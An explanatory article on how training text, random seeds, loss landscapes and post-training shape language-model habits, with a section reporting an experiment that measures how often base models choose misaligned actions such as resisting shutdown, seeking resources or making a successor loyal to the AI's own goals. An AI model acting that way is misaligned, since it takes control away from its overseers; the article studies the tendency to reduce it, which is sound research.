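# How pretraining priors and loss basins shape the tendencies of language models

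## What tendencies, priors and basins are

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The finished model usually has consistent habits that nobody specified, such as favourite answers or human-like errors of judgement. Researchers look for the origins of these habits in the text the model learned from, the course of its training run, and the shape of the space of possible models in which the run ended.

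Chat models asked for a metaphor about time usually answer that time is a river, though nothing in the request calls for one. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported near-identical river sentences from many different models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found the river in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers that Jiang's group had gathered from 43 other models. The two groups disagree about the remaining answers. Jiang's group saw a second cluster, time as a weaver, while Schaeffer's group found a long tail of rarer images. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer's group tried, so it is a strong example and probably not a typical one.

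A model's preference for the image of a river has at least three possible explanations. The image may have been common in the training text, this run may have happened to learn it when another run on the same text would have learned something else, or a network that says "river" may be the easiest one for training to find. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, gave three models that had not yet been trained as assistants an opening in the style of a cheerful assistant. Llama 3.1 wrote "river" in 87% of samples, while Olmo 3 wrote "thief" in 85% and Qwen3 wrote it in 76%. A preliminary check suggested that frequency in the training text alone does not predict which word a model favors. Because the models differ in text, design and run, the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

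### How training produces a model

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model's weights, written together as θ, are the numbers that determine these probabilities. Most current models have billions of weights.

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

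$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Here $s_t$ is the token at position t and $s_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss at a position is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats if it gave it a probability of 0.01.

Gradient descent does the lowering. For a small batch of text, the algorithm computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves all the weights a short step in the direction that reduces it:

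$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta_k)$$

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Practical optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, but the principle is the same.

A model's starting weights and the order of its training batches are random, and a number called the seed fixes both. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new models in the Pythia family of small research models, using nine seeds at each of five sizes, so that others could study the effect of the seed alone.

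Developers run this procedure in stages. The recipes published in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) show the proportions of these stages.

| Stage | Olmo 3 | K2-Horizon, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 15.1 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, then 50 or 100 billion more to extend the context length | About 1.9 trillion tokens, with the context length growing along the way |
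| Post-training | Supervised fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning | Five specialists trained by reinforcement learning and merged, then supervised fine-tuning |

Pretraining and midtraining both train the model to predict the next token, but midtraining uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. Together they produce the base model, which is the starting point for post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests with good answers. Preference training, often done with direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers in which one is ranked above the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

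A base model's output is therefore not simply a sample of what people write. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens are synthetic, and its midtraining text includes chat-formatted records of AI agents at work. Olmo 3's midtraining mix deliberately includes instructions and reasoning traces. A habit in a base model may come from human writing, but it may equally come from the output of earlier models. Fortier and colleagues suspect a similar influence in Qwen3, whose metaphors converged with less prompting than those of the other models.

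### A tendency is a difference in probabilities

A tendency is a behaviour that a model shows more often than the instructions or the task require, and shows stably across prompts and repeated samples. "More often" needs a point of comparison, so the natural way to write a tendency is as a difference:

$$\Delta(r) = p_\theta(r \mid x) - q(r \mid x)$$

For a prompt x, the first term is the probability that the model gives response r, and q is the probability that r would have without the habit.

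Choosing q is easy when all answers are equally good, as when a model is asked for a whole number from 1 to 30. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) defines preference as the way a model divides its probability among such answers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked for a random number in that range, which makes q exactly 1/30 for each number, and computed the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling. Each number's score is the product of its tokens' probabilities and the probability that the model then stops. Without that last factor, the score for "1" would include every answer that begins with a 1.

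His summary measure is the total variation distance from an even spread, which is roughly the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make the spread even. For the base version of gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, the distance was 0.135, and the number 17 had slightly less than an even share. After post-training the distance was 0.966, just under the maximum of 0.967, and 17 had a probability of 0.9996. Some number preferences do appear before post-training, however. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), Peter West and Christopher Potts found that 7 was already the most likely answer in the base models they studied, though it was much less dominant than in the post-trained versions.

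Other tendencies have no even spread to serve as q. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies human-like cognitive biases by comparing answers to two prompts. To test for anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number), the control prompt asks what share of a budget to allocate, and the treatment prompt first asks whether the share should exceed 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two prompts, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

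To compare two whole distributions P and Q, researchers often use the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_r P(r)\,\log\frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}$$

The divergence of a distribution P from a distribution Q is zero when the two are equal and grows as they become more different. It generally differs from the divergence of Q from P.

Two models can have the same loss and still differ in such habits. Suppose that in the test text the words "Time is a" continue with "river" half the time and with "thief" the other half. Model A gives "river" a probability of 0.8 and "thief" 0.2, model B gives the reverse, and the two make identical predictions everywhere else in the text. Both models then have an average loss at this spot of −½ ln 0.8 − ½ ln 0.2, or about 0.916 nats. Yet the KL divergence between them there is about 0.83 nats, and if each always writes its most probable word, A will always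 write "river" and B will always write "thief".

Training also puts very little pressure on either model to change. A perfectly balanced model would have a loss of 0.693 nats at this spot, an improvement of 0.223. If the phrase accounts for one test token in ten thousand, that would lower the overall loss by about 0.00002, too little to notice on a training curve.

Real runs behave similarly. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that Pythia models with different seeds grew further apart in KL divergence for a period early in training, while each model's loss kept falling.

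### Two meanings of "prior"

The behavioural prior is the set of probabilities that a base model gives to different responses before post-training changes them. It is specific to one trained model and always depends on the context, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can measure it. The 87% for "river" is one such measurement, for one kind of prompt. When Fortier and colleagues dropped the assistant-style opening, the same Llama model compared time to rubber bands and worms, among other things.

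The solution prior concerns weights. It describes how readily a given architecture, initialisation and optimiser yield one set of weights, or one overall function from text to probabilities, rather than another. It is there before the model has seen a single token. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, write down an idealised version. Let ρ(θ) be the probability density of the weights at the start. If training behaved like exact Bayesian inference, the density of ending at θ would be

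$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) \propto \rho(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)}$$

with L here standing for the loss summed over all the data. Between two sets of weights with equal loss, only ρ would then decide. A function that many different settings of the weights produce would collect the probability of all of them, which is why the volume of a region of weights can matter. Scherlis and Belrose think that this strong version is probably false for real networks and defend looser ones.

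Training the same architecture on different text changes the behavioural prior but not the solution prior. So a claim that a habit "comes from the prior" could mean that the model learned it from its training text, or that the network would have tended towards it when trained on a wide range of texts. These explanations require different experiments and remedies.

### Two meanings of "basin"

The loss landscape is the loss seen as a function of all the weights, as if each possible model were a point on a map and its loss the height of the ground. A landscape with a single weight w is enough to show the ambiguity in the word "basin". Take the loss

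$$L(w) = (w^2 - 1)^2$$

which is zero at w = −1 and at w = 1. Gradient descent with small steps will carry any positive starting point to 1, so one could call the whole positive half of the line the basin of that solution. But one could also mean the stretch around 1 where the loss stays below, say, 0.01, and that runs only from about 0.95 to 1.05. Scherlis and Belrose use "basin" for the region from which training flows to one place and have another word, "neighbourhood", for the region of low loss. Here "basin" always means a connected region around a trained model in which loss or performance stays nearly the same.

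The usual test of whether two models share a basin is the loss barrier, the rise in loss on the straight line between their weights. For models at $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, a common form is

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\alpha)\theta_A+\alpha\theta_B\big)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_A)-\alpha L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

In the example, the line from −1 to 1 crosses w = 0, where the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1 and the two solutions lie in different basins. With many weights the test is less conclusive, because a curved path may go around a ridge that the straight line crosses.

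Where a basin ends depends on what one measures and how much change one tolerates. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues added random noise to the weights of several models and tracked their benchmark scores. The scores stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. This sharp-edged plateau appears mainly when each answer is scored as right or wrong, while scores based on likelihood give a smooth surface.

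Chen and colleagues found that on the plateau the model's sentences often changed while its final answers stayed correct, so two models can share a basin in this sense and still word their answers differently. Scherlis and Belrose prefer a stricter definition, which includes only weights whose outputs stay within a small KL divergence of the original model's. This definition comes closer to "the same behaviour", at least on the inputs used to measure the divergence.

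### Testing inside and outside the training distribution

An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training data, and an out-of-distribution test uses examples that differ from it in some systematic way. For example, if every multiple-choice question in a training set lists the correct option first, one model might learn to find the correct option and another to pick the first. Both would score 100% on new questions from the same source. Shuffling the four options in each question would lower the second model's score to about 25%. In-distribution tests could not reveal this difference because both rules give the same answer to every question from that source.

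Evidence from actual pretraining is more limited and mixed. *Nexus* (2026) reports that a modified version of the AdamW optimiser reached lower loss on downstream tasks than ordinary AdamW at the same pretraining loss. Muon, another optimiser, showed no such advantage, and its downstream loss was about what its pretraining loss would predict. Downstream tasks are also only partly out of distribution for a model trained on much of the web. Chat is often a clearer departure from a base model's training data, although recipes like those of Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon have begun to make that difference less clear too.

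### From text to behaviour

The pretraining text forms a behavioural prior by making some responses probable in some contexts. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives, so this prior influences the path of later training, as do the seed and the solution prior. The path ends in a basin, where small changes to the weights from further training leave the behaviour roughly the same.

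This is a hypothesis, and any one link could be wrong even if the others are right. Itzhak and colleagues draw a causal graph for part of it, in which pretraining creates a latent bias, and fine-tuning data and randomness then affect how that bias shows in the output. They repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds but not the pretraining, so they can't separate the effect of the pretraining text from chance in the pretraining run. Separating the two takes several pretraining runs on identical text with different seeds. If the favourite metaphor changed from seed to seed, the text could not be the whole explanation. The link from basin to behaviour can be tested by looking for pairs of models that have opposite habits but no loss barrier between them.

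## How training text becomes a prior over behaviour

Next-token prediction trains a model to reproduce proportions. Suppose that a context c occurs N times in the training text and that the token v follows it $n_v$ times. Writing $q(v \mid c) = n_v/N$ for the proportions, the average loss over those N places is

$$-\sum_v q(v \mid c)\log p_\theta(v \mid c) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

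H(q) is the entropy of the text at this point, which measures how unpredictable the next token would be to someone who knew the exact proportions. It does not depend on the weights, so training can lower only the KL divergence, by moving the model's probabilities towards the proportions.

A behaviour gets its probability from these token probabilities. A behaviour B, such as refusing a request, is a set of responses with different wordings, and its probability is the sum of theirs:

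$$p_\theta(B \mid x) = \sum_{r \in B}\ \prod_i p_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_{<i})$$

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 stories in which an AI learns that its operators are about to shut it down, and in 600 of them the AI resists. A model that fits these stories perfectly, and draws on nothing else, will continue a new story of this kind with resistance 60% of the time. Adding 1,000 stories in which the AI accepts the shutdown lowers the figure to 600 in 2,000, or 30%. The size of the rest of the corpus does not affect this calculation, because only stories with a similar context count, so a small share of documents could have a large effect on one behaviour.

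Deleting all 1,000 stories has a less predictable effect. The model then has no proportion to reproduce, so its answer has to come from text it treats as similar, perhaps stories about employees facing dismissal. This is the usual case, since almost every long context is new. One set of weights produces all the predictions, so a training step on one passage also changes the predictions for others. Which other passages are affected depends on the solution prior as well as the text.

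The similarity can also lie in who is speaking. Web text has many kinds of author and character, and an ideal predictor would weigh them up:

$$p(r \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(r \mid x, z)$$

Here z stands for a kind of author or character. A prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" raises the weight of AI characters, so the answer depends partly on how the training text portrays them. The equation describes the output of an ideal predictor but doesn't specify how a network computes it. Under the persona selection model, a hypothesis about chat assistants, a similar picture is a fairly literal description of what the network does.

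### Models learn the simplest counts first

Real networks follow the counts in their training text, at least roughly. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. These included checkpoints from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, some GPT-2 models, and 18 small models that the group trained itself. Each of the 18 uses either the standard transformer architecture or one of two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. For each of six seeds, all three architectures were trained on the same text in the same order.

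The group measured the log-probability that each checkpoint gave to more than 110,000 words, in sentences that did not occur in any of the models' training data. It then tried to predict these values from three simple statistics:

- The frequency of the word in the corpus.
- Its n-gram probability, which is how often the word follows the n − 1 words before it. For "mat" in "on the mat", the 3-gram probability is the count of "on the mat" divided by the count of "on the".
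- Its semantic similarity to the context, computed from word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with related meanings close together).

The prediction was a linear regression, with the coefficients fitted separately for each checkpoint:

$$\log p_\theta(w \mid c) \approx b_0 + b_1 \log p_{\text{1-gram}}(w) + b_2 \log p_{\text{5-gram}}(w \mid c) + b_3\,\mathrm{sim}(w, c)$$

All the models went through the same phases. The coefficients on word frequency and similarity rose first, while the 5-gram coefficient stayed at or slightly below zero. Then the frequency coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose steeply, and finally both levelled off. In simple correlations, the models' predictions matched 1-gram probabilities best at first, then 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones declined, most of all in the larger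 models.

In the early phase, when word frequency dominates, the three statistics together explained as much as 86% to 98% of the variance in word probabilities, depending on the model. The fit then dropped, though it stayed at 50% or more even for the largest models. The drop was biggest for the largest Pythia models, which were also beginning to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks at this stage. Michaelov and colleagues infer that these models' predictions had come to depend on more complex cues.

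One of the simple habits never fully disappears. Even with 5-gram probability held constant, the models gave common words too much probability. This is a small tendency in its own right, since a perfect fit to the text would not include it.

The phases depended very little on the seed. From step 80 onwards, the word probabilities of any two of the 18 new models correlated at 0.93 or more, even across architectures. Fehlauer and colleagues measured a growing KL divergence between seeds, but the two results are compatible because a correlation over ordinary words can stay high while the probabilities drift apart. A high correlation is also weak evidence that models agree on rare choices, such as a favourite metaphor for time. The Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained on only about 2 billion tokens, so the evidence for one universal sequence of phases comes mostly from transformers.

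### Probable answers are easier to get right

A preference for frequent text also affects tasks in which frequency should be irrelevant. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so every coded message has exactly one correct decoding. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that language models would nevertheless decode common sentences more accurately than odd ones. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-word prediction.) Their argument starts from Bayes' rule:

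$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

If a network knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every output except the correct one, and the second factor would make no difference. But a trained network knows the cipher only approximately, so several outputs keep some probability. Suppose the coded message is 20 times more likely under the correct decoding than under a similar wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times more common as an English sentence. The odds are then five to one in favour of the wrong answer. If the network knew the cipher well enough to raise the first ratio to 1,000, the odds would be ten to one in favour of the right answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's errors should look as if it computed these two factors separately, not that it actually does.

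To test the prediction, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They used another language model to replace some words with less likely ones of the same length, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words in each altered sentence to make a third, even less probable set. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. GPT-4 also spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so poor spelling was not the cause.

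How common the task is also matters. A shift of 13 places is a popular way of hiding spoilers online, while other shifts are rare. GPT-4 decoded one sentence shifted by 12 places as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", when the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". Its answer was wrong but fluent, as the argument from Bayes' rule would suggest. The journal version of this work, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), reports similar gaps on other tasks. When GPT-4 reversed a list of words, it was 97% accurate if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% accurate if it was not. When it translated into Pig Latin, a children's word game, it was 42% accurate with the usual rules and 23% accurate with a rare variant.

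Newer models trained to reason are much more accurate. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to work through a problem in intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, the version released in September 2024. It was much more accurate on the cipher than GPT-4, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. It got 92% right when the answers were most probable and 47% when they were least probable.

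The effect of task frequency had become harder to find. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare variants of a task, partly because many scores were close to 100%. The group therefore made the tests harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1-preview sorted the words much more accurately into alphabetical order than into the reverse. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words, the rarer task, than from the first letters, although it was almost perfect at both (99.9% and 100%).

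In terms of Bayes' rule, a chain of thought might help by making the model's understanding of the cipher more exact, so that the frequency of the answer has less influence. Stronger reasoning models could then score near 100% on all these tasks and still favour frequent answers, though this would show only in harder problems or longer reasoning. The results for o1-preview fit this explanation but do not establish it, since OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training. The experiments show that errors vary with the frequency of the answer, but because none of them changed the training text, pretraining is only an inferred cause.

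### The alignment prior: a controlled test

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did change the text, to find out whether a model behaves worse because its training data contains so many accounts of AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In AI safety, an "aligned" system acts as the people responsible for it intend, and a "misaligned" one pursues something else. The group defines the alignment prior as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt gives it a particular persona. This is the behavioural prior restricted to one class of behaviours and one kind of character.

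The experiment compared four models of 6.9 billion weights, with the same architecture. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens of web text, and midtraining added 50 billion more. The midtraining text included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would be familiar with the format of the later test. The training data differed as follows:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, including whatever it happens to say about AI.
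- **Filtered:** the same corpus without documents that a list of search terms had flagged, 9.3% of the pretraining data. Other documents from the corpus took their place.
- **Misalignment upsampled:** the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action, about 1% of the tokens in both stages.
- **Alignment upsampled:** the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action.

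The test consists of 4,174 questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, for example, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned option always has some practical appeal, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Every question came in eight formats, which combined four wordings with both orders of the answers.

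Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. The synthetic documents describe situations like the ones in those 2,671, with an average of about 2,800 documents per question in each direction. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and the group wrote no documents for them.

The unfiltered base model chose the misaligned action on 45% of the article questions and 40% of the textbook questions. The filtered model chose it on 31% and 22%. The rates were 51% and 40% with the added misalignment documents, and 9% and 6% with the added alignment documents. The benefit of the alignment documents therefore extended to situations they did not describe, while the small harm from the misalignment documents did not.

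Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, with over two million example conversations followed by preference training. They also tried adding the synthetic documents late, to one set of models only during midtraining and to another in an extra billion tokens of training at the very end. Both versions used about 500 million synthetic tokens, roughly a tenth of the amount in the main experiment.

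The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last three columns cover article questions after post-training and differ in the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question. "HHH" is a prompt that calls the model a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training data | Base, article | Base, textbook | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, "AI assistant" | Post-trained, HHH |
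|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 33.5 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 31.4 | 27.7 |
| Misalignment, throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 26.8 | 20.9 |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 46.8 | 42.3 |
| Misalignment, at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| Alignment, throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 9.3 |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
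| Alignment, at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 14.4 | 9.4 |

Post-training narrowed the differences between the models but did not remove them. Without a system prompt, the model trained with alignment documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13% of the time, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. However, the first model's rate had risen during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in subject, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concern harmful requests from users, while the test is about AI systems that deceive or seek power.

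Calling the unfiltered model an AI assistant in the system prompt raised its rate from 35% to 41%, but doing so barely affected the filtered model. One would expect this if the unfiltered model had learned something unfavourable about AI characters in particular. The base models' prompts also identified the model as an AI, so their results are best compared with the "AI assistant" column. By that comparison, post-training improved the unfiltered model by less than four points.

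Documents added late had the largest effect on base models. Post-training removed much of that effect, and the amount removed depended on the prompt. Without a system prompt, adding alignment documents only in midtraining gave about half the improvement of including them throughout. With the HHH prompt, it gave about four fifths. Adding them at the very end gave about nine tenths of the improvement without a system prompt. A developer could therefore train an existing base model on such documents without repeating its pretraining.

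### How far the experiment supports the inference

Each question has two options and appears with them in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%, and a model that guessed at random would average 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% is not far from that, and it had the strongest preference for one answer position of all the models. A rise from 45% to 51% could therefore mean that the model had become more misaligned, or only that it had become less able to tell the options apart.

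The models that received misalignment documents late provide better evidence, since guessing cannot produce 67% or 74%. It also cannot produce the 9% from the model that received alignment documents throughout. Together, these results are good evidence that text about AI can move a base model's choices in either direction. The evidence that ordinary web text has already made models misaligned is weaker, because it depends on the difference between the unfiltered and filtered models, and the filter removed much more than unfavourable stories. Many of the terms that most often triggered it were technical, such as "machine learning" and "neural networks".

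The synthetic documents may also resemble the test too closely. Thousands of documents that describe a situation and endorse one response are close to a set of worked answers. The textbook questions are a partial check, because no documents match them. But the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option style and on many of the same themes. Someone who had learned from the documents to pick the more cautious and obedient option would do well on both sets, without any particular view of how an AI behaves.

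Tice and colleagues also tested a less direct approach. They added fiction with admirable AI characters to midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. These stories lowered the rate of misaligned choices much less than the targeted documents did. The group suggests that fiction spends many of its tokens on plot and scenery, or that a model of this size cannot generalise from everyday kindness to a decision about its own shutdown. The models also differed little in traits such as openness and extraversion on general personality questionnaires. The evidence therefore supports a fairly specific prior about a certain kind of dilemma, but doesn't establish a broadly good character.

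The result that fits worst comes from the model trained on misalignment documents throughout. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model under every system prompt, and also with no system prompt (27% against 35%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. That could explain why the models that were trained on such documents only late ended up worse than the unfiltered one.

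But the anomaly began before post-training. This model received about eleven times as many misalignment documents as the late versions, yet as a base model its rate was much lower, at 51% compared with 67% and 74%. The rate fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents had not changed. The group found no obvious mistake in the set-up that would explain the fall. Simple counting, as in the shutdown example, predicts that more documents of one sort make the behaviour more likely, but that did not happen here. Either the order of the text or chance matters a good deal.

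The experiment cannot distinguish between these because each condition had only one pretraining run. There were no repeats because a full run took about 20,000 GPU hours, at an estimated cost of $35,000. The reported standard errors, mostly one or two percentage points, describe variation across the eight question formats, not across seeds. The unfiltered model also started from an existing checkpoint, and the models with documents throughout had their data in a different order. A gap of six or eight points might be due to the seed, but the 36-point gap between the unfiltered and alignment-upsampled base models is unlikely to be, especially as the two late versions show the same effect.

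Two further tests measured how robust the alignment prior was. In the first, more training on about 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions left each model's rate close to its level after post-training. At least for this kind of training, that is evidence against elasticity, the claim that models drift back towards their pretraining. In the second, fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice produced broad misbehaviour in all four models, and the alignment documents gave no meaningful protection.

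It is unclear how much of this applies to larger models. The models in the experiment had 6.9 billion weights and could answer multiple-choice questions, but they could not carry out the long tasks in which misaligned actions would do damage. Their post-training also included no reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues ran the same test on the finished 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, whose developers used a longer training recipe and none of these synthetic documents. Without a system prompt, it chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, about as often as the best models in the experiment. A model can therefore reach this rate without such documents, although Olmo 3 differs from the other models in too many ways to show what lowered its rate.

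## What post-training does to the prior

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining on a new set of examples, so it pulls the model's probabilities towards the proportions in those examples and can introduce a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

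Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, each scored by a numerical reward. The model's output probabilities after training therefore depend on its probabilities before training, and for one common version of the method, an exact formula relates the two.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training on reward alone can push a model into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which may be the base model or the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. For a prompt x, training then looks for the distribution π that maximises

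$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here r is the reward for answer y, and β is the price of moving away from the reference model. Dividing by β does not change which π is best. Writing out the KL divergence as an average turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

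Now define a candidate distribution, with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives r/β = log(π*/π_ref) + log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$\log Z(x)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

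The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | New probability, β = 1 | New probability, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
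| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

At β = 1, the exponential multiplies B by 2.7 and C by 7.4, and A remains the usual answer even though its reward is zero. At β = 0.25, the factors are about 55 and 2,981, and C becomes the usual answer. The KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.12 nats at β = 1 and 3.67 nats at β = 0.25.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

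$$\frac{\pi^*(a\mid x)}{\pi^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,a)-r(x,b))/\beta}$$

If a and b earn the same reward, the exponential equals one and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. A model that compared time to a river nine times as often as to a thief will still do so at the optimum if both metaphors earn the same reward. This is true for every value of β, so pushing harder towards reward elsewhere does not even out the two. A tendency can therefore persist through post-training because the reward does not depend on it.

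The same equation gives the extra reward needed to offset a preference in the prior. A was 90 times as likely as C before post-training, so for the two to become equally likely, C's reward must exceed A's by β ln 90, or about 4.5β. That is 4.5 points at β = 1 and 1.1 points at β = 0.25.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model, but it rests on the same result. Solving the formula for the reward gives

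$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. DPO treats the first term as the reward and adjusts the model until these implicit rewards fit the rankings in the data. The old probabilities enter through π_ref, just as they do in reinforcement learning.

### When raters favour familiar text

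If ties keep their old ratio, post-training should leave a model about as varied as before wherever many answers are equally good. But in Ansari's random-number test, post-training turned a nearly even spread into a near-certain 17. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute such losses to the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have long found that people like familiar text and think it more truthful, so raters may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. The group calls this typicality bias and models it as an extra term in the reward:

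$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

The reference model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt, so it disappears into Z. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref) is π_ref raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

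Any positive bias puts γ above one, which widens the gap in probability between equally good answers. At γ = 2, a 90:10 split becomes 8,100:100, or about 99% to 1%. Post-training has then made the answer that was already most likely under the prior nearly the only one the model gives.

To measure α, the group used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, a base model's log-probabilities predicted which answer the raters found more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, with standard errors of about 0.07. The chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher for an answer with a large advantage in likelihood (one standard deviation above the average difference) than for one with an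 equally large disadvantage.

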